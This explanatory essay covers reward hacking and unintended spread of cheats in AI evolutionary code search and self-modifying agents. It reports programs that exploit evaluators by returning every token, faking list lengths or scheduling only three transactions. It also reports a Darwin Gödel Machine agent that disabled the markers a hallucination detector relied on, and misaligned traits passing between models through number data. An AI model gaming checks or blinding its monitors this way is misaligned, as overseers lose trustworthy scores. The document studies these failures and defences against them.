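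### How a trick reaches later programs

Suppose a program contains a trick that earns it a very high score. When that program becomes a parent, the model usually edits only part of its code, so the trick can pass to the offspring unchanged. The model can also copy the trick into the code of an unrelated parent, because OpenEvolve's prompts include other stored programs as examples. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, these examples were the three highest-scoring programs and two chosen for diversity.

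Their settings heavily favour the top program. The software picks a parent from the top 20% by score in 70% of rounds, and from the rest otherwise. Each island holds at most five programs, so if the software applies the percentages to each island separately, the top 20% is a single program. A cheating program with the best score on its island would then be the parent of 70% of new programs there, and would probably appear as an example in many of the other prompts.

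The cells slow this down a little, because an offspring with the same score can't replace its parent. But an offspring that uses the trick in longer or shorter code belongs in a different cell, where it can replace a lower-scoring program that doesn't cheat. A grid meant to preserve variety could therefore fill up with versions of the same cheat.

### Cheats in AlphaEvolve

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that a program had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, a program can define its own kind of list and choose what number is returned when other code checks its length. If the evaluator counts the items in a solution this way, it gets whatever number the program has chosen.

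The program controlled an object that the evaluation function relied on, so it did not need to modify the function itself. An evaluator could prevent this particular trick by converting the output to plain numbers before counting them.

Another user said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Bäuerle and colleagues say such cheats are common but don't give a count.

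Georgiev and colleagues trace some of AlphaEvolve's cheats to evaluators that only approximate a mathematical condition. For example, if a function must never be negative, an evaluator may check only a limited number of points, so the function can be negative between them. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's internal activity. The cheating occurred in a related search for test prompts, where the evaluator counted a missing response as a success until the researchers changed the rule.

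In the search for probe designs, a design's score depended partly on the random numbers used in training, and Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came from lucky scores. They reduced the noise by training each design several times. Offspring don't inherit a lucky score as they would a cheat, but a lucky program can keep its inflated score in the archive and remain a parent when better designs should have replaced it.

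Late in this search, the best programs also contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect the comments came from a prompt that asked the model for crazy ideas. They don't say whether programs inherited the comments from their parents, but this was possible. Comments have no effect when a program runs, but the language model reads them when it writes the next version, so they could influence a program's descendants without changing its score.

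### A missing step in the cache study

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to save memory in language models. A model stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt in a key-value cache, which can become very large. The evolved programs had to decide which tokens to keep, and the evaluator measured how well the model answered questions with the smaller cache.

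In two of four runs with varied settings, the best program was supposed to discard 88% of the cache, yet it scored 95.6, almost the same as the model's 95.7 with the full cache. Poudel and colleagues were suspicious, inspected the programs and found that they discarded nothing.

The starting program ordered the token positions so that the k most important came last, then returned only the last k. The evolved programs left out the second step, which was a few characters of code, and returned every position. The evaluator never checked how many positions it received. With the missing step restored, the two evolved programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

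The runs were separate, so the language model must have made this deletion at least twice, and neither program inherited it from the other.

The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 rounds and 12 islands. This time, comments in the code marked the part the model was meant to edit, and the step that selected the tokens was outside it. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention these markers, and the software applied edits to any part of the file.

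By round 1,073, the run had produced a legitimate program that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' own best method. It used the same three measures of a token's importance as that method, which no program from earlier runs with this kind of starting point had done. By round 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 had replaced it as the best, and OpenEvolve did not retain the legitimate program. The new program had altered the locked code and, once again, kept every token.

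The cheat came from a different lineage than the legitimate program. Poudel and colleagues attribute the displacement to a mutation outside the editable region, not to selection against the three measures. The mutation explains where the cheat came from, but the legitimate program was displaced because the retention rule kept the program with the higher score, which is selection on a faulty measurement.

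Of three such runs, only this one finished, and Poudel and colleagues don't report how many descendants the cheat left.

### How far one cheat spread

The best measurement of spread comes from *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, IBM, 2026), which analysed 600 runs of OpenEvolve and two related search methods on five tasks. Each run produced 200 programs.

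One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. Some programs scheduled only three of them, and the evaluator accepted the result. The top cheating program scored five times as high as the best programs the model wrote without evolution.

Such a program came first in 3 of the 120 runs on this task. In all three, cheating programs filled the entire upper part of the archive. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the cheat, and more than a third of all the programs produced had the cheat's score.

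Later programs almost certainly got the trick from earlier ones, either as offspring or through the examples in the prompt. Oved and colleagues don't trace the programs' ancestry, but the trick is too common within a single run for the model to have plausibly invented it each time. Suppose instead that every program had the same independent chance of containing the trick, and that any program with it would come first in its run. For only 3 of 120 runs to contain the trick, that chance would have to be about 1 in 8,000. A run of 200 programs would then contain an average of 0.025 programs with the trick, but the worst run had about 70.

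The trick also depended on the model. The main runs used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, but when Oved and colleagues repeated the task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

### Checking the evaluator before a run

AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that checks the evaluator and the rest of the set-up for known ways to cheat before a run. Users can also try the evaluator on sample programs first. Bäuerle and colleagues found the critique effective against common loopholes, but cheats still often appeared during runs. They did not compare experiments with and without the agent, and they describe the evidence for their tools as limited.

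A list of known tricks will miss any that nobody has seen yet. The mathematicians dealt with this by doing a short run, inspecting the results, fixing the evaluator and starting again. Kramár and colleagues recommend a similar process, with each run longer than the last and extra measurements that don't affect the score.

### Barring suspected cheats from parenthood

Ishibashi and colleagues built a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads each program after the evaluator has scored it. If the agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator, the program cannot become a parent.

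They tested Vesper on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Without the second agent, the stronger of their two models produced programs with scores above ten billion. These scores are easy to recognise as false because the circles' total area is at most 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore ignored all scores above 3 when they reported results for the runs without detection.

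| Model | Agents could read records of past attempts | Programs flagged as cheats | Best valid score with detection | Best valid score without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that detection improved the stronger model's results. The best valid score was never higher with detection, and it was lower in three of the four comparisons. Detection uses part of a fixed token budget, which leaves fewer tokens for writing programs. With only two runs per condition, the differences could also be due to chance.

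The comparison doesn't show that barring cheats is useless, because it measures the best valid program rather than how many cheats remained among the parents, and the cut-off at 3 removed the obvious cheats from the final results anyway. Many problems have no such limit, and a user working on one of them would have no simple way to tell a cheat from a breakthrough.

The share of flagged programs doubled when the agents could read records of past attempts. The agents may have picked up tricks, or ideas that led to tricks, from one another's records. If so, a trick could spread even when the program that first used it never had offspring. Ishibashi and colleagues don't examine this, and two runs are too few to settle it.

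### Stricter checks on the output

After the first cache failure, Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to reject any program that returned the wrong number of positions. To protect the locked code, they propose that OpenEvolve refuse edits outside the marked region, which they estimate would take about ten lines, and that the prompt mention the rule. The check on the number of positions stops the trick they found. But they repaired and retested the two cheating programs without repeating the searches that produced them, so their result doesn't show whether evolution would have found another loophole.

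Oved and colleagues' tasks give a rough idea of how much the evaluator matters. In a task about scheduling requests to language models, the best program in 22 of 120 runs failed a check on how many requests it had served. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks already validated the solutions, and none of the 240 runs on those tasks ended with a cheat. One of the two was circle packing, where Vesper's programs had reached ten billion. The evaluator may explain the difference from Vesper's result, but Vesper also used stronger models and gave its agents access to files.

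Rerunning a suspicious program does not always reveal cheating. In a task about sending data between cloud servers, some programs supplied false prices for the network connections. The evaluator used those prices to calculate the cost, so a second run gave the same false result. Oved and colleagues found the cheat only by comparing the network in the program's answer with the real one.

### Limits on near-duplicates

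A filter against duplicates might help stop a cheat from filling an archive. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a system based on OpenEvolve that can also train its language model during the search. A new program that is identical to any stored program apart from its comments gets a score of −0.3. This penalty is meant to stop the model from earning rewards by repeating its best program, and the paper doesn't report testing it against cheats.

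A filter that removes only identical programs would probably do little against cheating programs, since changing a single line is enough to pass it. The 69 cheating programs in the IBM study all differed from one another. A useful filter would have to compare what programs do, for instance by grouping those that leave out the same transactions.

Wang and colleagues also enlarged the archive from 70 programs, a size close to OpenEvolve's default, to 10,000. Searches with small archives progressed faster at first but then stalled, and those with the large archive did better in long runs. A large archive should also protect honest programs for a while, because the software discards nothing until the archive is full, but it wouldn't stop the software from choosing cheats as parents.

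### How well judges and hidden tests detect cheating

Vesper relies on a language model's judgement, and Ishibashi and colleagues don't measure how often it is wrong. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured this for coding agents working on 154 difficult programming problems. Each agent could see and edit the test file and the script that ran the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and also asked language models to judge the finished code.

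On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known cheats. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. These results rest on very few cases, because the solutions used to compare the judges contained only 12 confirmed cheats, and the reported rates imply that only about four of those were on clearly specified problems. GPT-5 missed two of the 12, both on a problem with a faulty test. People checked only the solutions that some method had flagged, plus a sample of the others, so some cheats may remain undetected.

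The hidden tests were less reliable. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were cheats and three were partial solutions that relied on shortcuts, but four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed three shortcut solutions by Claude Code, which passed all the tests without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judges worked better, though they expect contest problems to be easier to judge than large codebases.

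In EvilGenie, the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less, although their cheating may have moved to harder problems. This complicates the claim by Ishibashi and colleagues that more capable models cheat more, which they based on two models and one task.

Judging is harder in an evolutionary search, because a cheating program that the judge misses can have descendants. Vesper's stronger model produced about 26 flagged programs per run when its agents could not read past attempts. If a judge missed 5% of cheats independently, the chance that at least one of 26 would get through is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. Its offspring would share most of its code, so the judge would probably miss many of them too. Ofria's test for fast replicators in Avida failed similarly, by letting through the mutants it could not detect.

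### What inheritance adds

If evolution helped only by producing many programs, asking a model for new programs without inheritance and keeping the best would work just as well. Researchers often compare the two methods using equal numbers of programs. Oved and colleagues point out that this is unfair, because evolution prompts contain old programs and use far more tokens. In their main experiments, one evolved program cost about six times as much as one independent sample.

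When evolution and sampling were given the same number of tokens and the cheats were removed, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and search method. Sampling was slightly better in one of those 12. Evolution was 23% to 28% better in the other three combinations, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible.

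Inheritance mattered more with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With it, evolution beat sampling by 6% to 59% on the three computer-systems tasks. Oved and colleagues call their main figures lower bounds because, at the largest budget they compared, evolution was still improving while sampling had nearly stopped improving.

Wang and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained small models on such problems. Training that always restarted from the initial program did much worse than training that built on stored programs, and even worse than a search that used stored programs with no training. They argue that a model is very unlikely to write an advanced program in one attempt but can reach it through many small improvements.

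The cache cheat needed only one small deletion, so it could arise without a long chain of ancestors. In the scheduling task, inheritance let a rare trick spread until it filled a third of a run. Independent sampling would prevent that spread, but a user who keeps the highest-scoring of thousands of samples could still end up with a cheat, even if only one sample cheats. If independent samples contained the scheduling trick at the rate estimated above, 1 in 8,000, a set of 8,000 would include it about 63% of the time.

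### Replicators or copied exploits

The scheduling cheat was an unintended replicator. It passed from program to program, and its effect on the score determined how many copies the software made. It did almost none of the work the designers wanted. Like Sims's falling towers, it needed no copying code of its own. In three runs it took over the part of the archive that supplied most parent programs.

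The evidence is weaker for the other cases. The cheat in the longer cache run displaced a better program and was well placed to leave offspring, but nobody has published how many it left. The list with a false length was an exploit, but the user didn't report whether any other program inherited it.

None of these programs was a parasite, and none is known to have interfered with the choice of parents or the wording of prompts. They multiplied only because of their high scores, so a corrected evaluator would remove their advantage if someone also used it to rescore the archive. Otherwise, the old programs would keep their false scores and still be used as parents and examples. Agents that edit their own code might be harder to remove, because they can also change how they produce the next version.

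## Self-modifying coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves AI agents, each of which produces offspring by editing its own code. A change to that code can therefore spread by raising the agent's score or by making the agent better at producing working offspring. In AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, by contrast, a fixed language model edits the evolving programs, which solve some outside problem.

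The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code only when it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests on programming tasks. EURISKO had also changed its own rules, but Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, repeat Schmidhuber's point that it relied heavily on its user to remove the bad ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead uses software to select which agents to keep.

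### How an agent produces a child

Each agent is a set of Python files around a language model whose weights stay fixed. The files contain the agent's prompts, its tools and the order of its steps. The first agent is deliberately simple, with one tool that runs commands and another that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then works as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from the archive.
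2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code. The result is the child, which inherits everything the parent left alone.
4. The software tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive. Otherwise the software discards it.

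An agent that passes the last step stays in the archive permanently, however low its score. The score affects only how often the software chooses the agent as a parent. Each agent has a weight of

s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))).

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible, presumably because they have nothing left to improve.

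A childless agent that solves 50% of the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the first agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents are almost equally likely to be chosen.

The archive and the selection rule are outside the agents' own code, and agents cannot change them.

### Results with and without self-modification

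Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Each run produced 80 agents. The table gives the best agent's score on a subset of each benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
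| First agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance the most, because one bad modification then affected every later agent. In the full run on SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents.

The size of these differences is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. One run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000. The improvement on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, was smaller than on the subset.

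The gains don't seem to come from exploiting one benchmark, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. Its code also improved results with a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks with the evolved code and 19.0% with the original. The best agent from the Polyglot run, which had evolved with o3-mini, transferred less well to two other models, beating the starting agent by only about one percentage point.

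When o1 proposed an improvement, it could see the hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposal could have leaked the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

### Selection for working offspring

An agent leaves descendants only if its children can edit code, so the retention rule favours agents that are good at modifying themselves, as well as those with high scores.

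Suppose a fraction v of an agent's children work. While the agent has few children, the number it adds to the archive grows in proportion to s × v, so doubling v has the same effect as doubling s. An agent that solves 40% of tasks would have to improve to just over 51% to double s. The advantage shrinks later because each working child lowers the parent's weight. If the archive's total weight stays roughly constant, the number of working children eventually grows with the square root of s × v, so doubling v gives only about 1.4 times as many. Broken children don't count towards n, so they leave the parent's weight unchanged.

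In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every modification. The evolved agents were apparently better than the first agent at producing working children. This could be a by-product of selection for coding ability, since changing an agent's code is itself a coding task. Zhang and colleagues chose coding benchmarks for this reason, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from selection for coding ability and how much from selection for producing working children.

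### A perfect score from a defeated measurement

Language models sometimes write text that looks like a tool's output without having called the tool. In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't do this. They tested each agent on three tasks, with a maximum average score of 2.0. To detect imitated tool calls, they relied on markers that the agent's own code added to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had only imitated a tool call.

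Agent 96 scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution. Agent 114 scored 2.0 without solving the problem. It had ignored an instruction to leave the markers alone, and its code no longer produced them, so the detector found none.

Agent 114 had the highest score in the archive. Zhang and colleagues found the exploit in its code changes, which the archive stores along with each agent's parent. They don't say what prompted them to look. Agent 114's lineage contained only two modifications, and the second had disabled the markers. Agent 96's ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several ways to prevent or remove invented calls.

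Agents could not see the detection code while they modified themselves. Exploits were more frequent when the code was visible to them, though Zhang and colleagues give no counts. Hiding the code didn't prevent this exploit, because the evaluator relied on evidence that the agent produced. EURISKO had a similar weakness, since its rules could edit the record of credit for discoveries.

This was an evaluator exploit, but there is no evidence that it was a replicator. Zhang and colleagues mention no descendants of agent 114. If the usual selection rule applied, it could not have had any, because its score was perfect. GenProg's stopping rule limited exploits in much the same way. An exploit that raised an agent's score to just below perfect could have made that agent a frequent parent.

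### Scoring agents by their descendants

A high score doesn't guarantee good offspring. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore choose parents by the results of their whole clade, meaning an agent together with all its descendants. The estimate is

tasks the clade has solved / tasks the clade has attempted.

For example, if an agent has solved 3 of 10 tasks and its only child has solved 18 of 20, the parent's estimate is 21/30, or 70%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would still give the parent the low weight of an agent that solves 30%.

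The software draws a random number for each agent from a distribution based on the clade's successes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary widely for clades with few tests, so the software sometimes picks an agent from a new lineage over the one with the highest estimate. The draws vary less as the budget runs out. The software can also spend a round testing an existing agent on one more task instead of creating a new one, and it usually tests agents with good scores.

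Wang and colleagues checked the estimate against the best score among each agent's descendants, leaving out test results that would have made the comparison circular. With agents weighted by their number of tests, the correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. For the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses, it was 0.29 and 0.38.

The final agents differed less. With 800 task evaluations per system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, they scored 30.5% and 27.1%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in computing time was much clearer. It used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks raised the score on those tasks from 53.2%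 to 61.4%, and the score on related tasks that the run had not used from 34.8% to 40.1%.

Under Wang and colleagues' rule, selection acts on lineages, so an exploit also benefits the ancestors of the agent that finds it. Suppose an honest agent and its four descendants have together solved 25 of 50 tasks. A new child then finds an exploit and passes all 20 of its tests. The honest ancestor's estimate rises from 50% to 64%, so it will probably have more children, and these will inherit whatever made the exploit easy to find. The exploiting child will also receive more tests because of its high score, and every pass will raise its ancestors' estimates further. Wang and colleagues report no such case.

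### Making the modification procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt, written for coding tasks, to instruct o1 on how to propose improvements. Jenny Zhang, who co-led that project, also led a successor without this fixed step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a hyperagent as a single editable program that combines a task agent, which does the task, with a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. The first meta agent's instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase.

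On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the original. Zhang and colleagues also tried two tasks outside coding, in which agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper or wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on unseen tests over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
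| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every modification | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. The advantage over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant.

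A further experiment tested whether the modification procedure had itself improved. Zhang and colleagues gave agents that had evolved on these two tasks a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. An evolved meta agent paired with the original task agent improved the score by 0.620. The original meta agent improved it by only 0.100 when paired with an evolved task agent, and not at all when paired with the original one. Meta agents had therefore evolved a general ability to produce better offspring.

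This ability seems to help early progress more than final performance. When meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant.

Some hyperagents also began to keep notes for later generations. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh. According to another, generation 66 had become far too lenient and accepted 94% of papers. Later agents read these notes before deciding what to change, so a note can influence an agent's descendants without being part of the code that does the task. A wrong note could also influence them until someone corrected it.

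Ideas can also cross between lineages because a meta agent can read the whole archive. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that relies on this more heavily, basing each modification on comparisons across tasks and lineages. In such systems, a record of parents is not enough to show where a trait came from.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the selection rule, which could favor exploits. Agents with perfect scores can now be parents. The formula for s now uses the average of the three best scores as its midpoint instead of a fixed 0.5, which keeps selection strong as agents improve. For agents without children, the old formula gave a score of 0.99 about twice the weight of a score of 0.5. If the best honest agents score 0.5 and one agent gets a perfect score by cheating, the new formula gives the cheating agent about six times their weight. Once three agents have the exploit,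 the midpoint is 1.0 and each of them has about 75 times the weight of an honest agent.

A procedure can be editable without being under selection. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one agent edits itself and a second agent, and the second agent improves optimization programs. In the paper's pseudocode, the archive stores only these programs, and the latest version of the agents works on whichever program the software picks. A change to the agents therefore persists until they edit it again, even if the programs get worse.

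### Agents that chose the parents

In the main hyperagent experiments, agents could not modify the code that selects parents. Zhang and colleagues let them rewrite it in one additional experiment. The code initially chose parents at random, and in each round the newest agent in the archive used its own version to choose the next parents.

In all five runs, agents soon replaced random choice with versions of a standard method that balances high scores against a bonus for agents with few children. Some later versions added bonuses for recent agents or for top performers. Average test scores were 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with selection that agents could edit and 0.532 with the handwritten rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

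This design would allow a lineage to take over without scoring well. The newest agent always chooses the next parent, so a rule that favours new agents also favours the agent that carries it. An agent whose rule was to always pick the newest agent would choose itself. Its child would then make the next choice, usually by the same rule. If 95% of children kept the rule, it would take about 20 births on average for one to lose it, and until then every new agent would come from the same lineage.

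The bonus for recent agents is a mild version of such a rule, and it was only one of several terms. Zhang and colleagues present it as part of a search strategy. They don't report whether it made agents choose themselves more often.

### Whether any lineage spread by influencing its own retention

Nobody has shown this for an unintended trait in any of these systems. The clearest case of spread is agent 24 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run. It could replace an exact piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and many later agents descended from it. This ability probably helped agents modify themselves as well as solve tasks. If so, it affected whether they were retained, but it was also the kind of improvement the designers wanted.

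Another change in the best agent's history may have had the same double effect. It makes the agent try again if its solution is empty or changes only test files. In the published code, this check also appears to run during self-modification, where it would prevent some failed attempts at producing a child. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much each change spread because it improved scores and how much because it led to more working children.

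The designs can also favor agents that make trivial changes, because a child doesn't have to be better than its parent to enter the archive. Suppose two agents have the same score, but one makes ambitious changes that leave half its children unable to edit code, while the other makes trivial changes that break nothing. At first, the second agent will add twice as many children to the archive. If its children inherit the tendency to make trivial changes, that tendency is an unintended replicator, because it spreads by avoiding the improvements the system is meant to find.

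The selection rule's penalty for having children would not stop this. When an agent with a weight of 0.5 has its first working child, its own weight falls to 0.25, but a child with the same score adds 0.5, so the lineage's total weight rises to 0.75. Clade scores might not stop it either, since near-copies keep a lineage's average steady, while failed experiments lower the average of a lineage with larger changes.

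In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposes each change, which limits how trivial the changes can be. Hyperagents choose their own changes, so they have more freedom. Zhang and colleagues have published their full logs, so someone could check whether the lineages that made the smallest changes left the most descendants.

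## Models trained on the outputs of other models

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherit code, and the weights of the language model inside them never change. Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, often in rounds like this:

1. A model, the "teacher", answers thousands of prompts.
2. A filter, or another model acting as a judge, discards some of the answers.
3. The developers train a new model, the "student", on the rest.
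4. If the student does well enough, it becomes a teacher in the next round.

A student can inherit anything that affects what its teacher writes, such as factual errors, tone, formatting or preferences. In some pipelines every student starts from the same base model, so only the data passes from one generation to the next. In others the student starts from its parent's weights and inherits through both the weights and the data. A filter can remove a trait only if it can detect the trait in the text, and some traits pass through data that seems unrelated to them.

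### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls. They reported the same effect for harmful tendencies, and when the training data was code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

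1. Give the teacher a standing instruction, such as "You love cats", and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, until 10,000 remain.
3. Train a student on these answers without the instruction. The student starts as a copy of the same model.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

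In one of their tests, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. The size of the effect varies widely between traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved owls named owls as their favourite 9% of the time, while students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named crimson 65% of the time. When the teachers hated owls or crimson, the figures were 0% and 3%. Those students still gave the trait a higher probability than the original model did, so they had picked up an association with it but not a preference for it.

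The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why, and a simple version fits in a few lines. Suppose both start with weights θ, and the teacher takes one small training step Δ = −ε∇L, where L is the error that the teacher's training reduces. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output changes with the weights. A student that takes a small step to reduce the squared difference moves by δ = ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Then

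Δ · δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, and for small steps the student's error L cannot rise. This holds whatever the inputs are about, but not if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect, which could be zero.

### Why some traits pass and others do not

An instruction can give a teacher a trait without changing its weights, so the theorem does not directly cover this case. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured the average change the instruction caused in the model's internal activity. The direction of this change is called a steering vector. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in nearly the same direction.

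Removing this shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost eliminated the effect on the student. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

The account also predicts which traits will pass to a student. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the animal's steering vector to an untrained model and recorded how often the model named the animal. These rates had a correlation of 0.75 with how often students trained on numbers named the same animal. The vector had no effect for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, and preferences for those animals never passed to a student. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them.

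Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, and found that cat preferences passed best with fewer of these weights and eagle preferences with more. Neither passed when they trained all the model's weights, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. But they used only 10,000 examples, and training all the weights may need more data or different settings. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method is not public.

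How often a student shows an inherited trait also depends on the prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers had the same system prompt in training and testing. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9%. An evaluator that uses a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

A teacher model can also pass traits to student models through ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased existing text. Two of five traits passed strongly to students despite strict filtering, two passed weakly and one did not pass measurably.

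Harmful traits may pass only partly from one model to another. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies a form of training in which one model can write the answers while a different model, the teacher, supplies the training signal. Students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned, but less so than their teachers. When the model that wrote the answers and the teacher were misaligned in different ways, the students' behaviour closely matched the teacher's.

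### Ten generations without a judge

Most of these experiments stop after one student, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They taught a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers that the owl-preferring model generated, and then used each student's numbers to train the next.

Across three chains, the first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because the first teachers' output passed the filter well, so the rates may not be typical.

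A model could also carry the trait without showing it. Without the system prompt, tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction on all 20 test questions. Adding this shift to the untreated model, also without a system prompt, made it mention owls in 19% of answers.

The filter's pass rate varied unexpectedly between teachers. Eight teachers, trained in the same way apart from the random seed, all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One chain ended because its teacher mostly wrote text instead of numbers. In a pipeline that pools data from several teachers, those whose answers pass more often would supply more of the training data, and their other traits would spread with it.

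### What a judge can add

A judge can introduce its own traits even if the student reads nothing it wrote. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* describes a method that starts with existing pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The method keeps the pairs for which instructing a model to have a trait most increases its preference for the better answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on the selected pairs strengthens the trait, even when the student is a different model from the one that selected them. Transfer through selected answers may therefore depend less on the models matching than transfer through numbers does.

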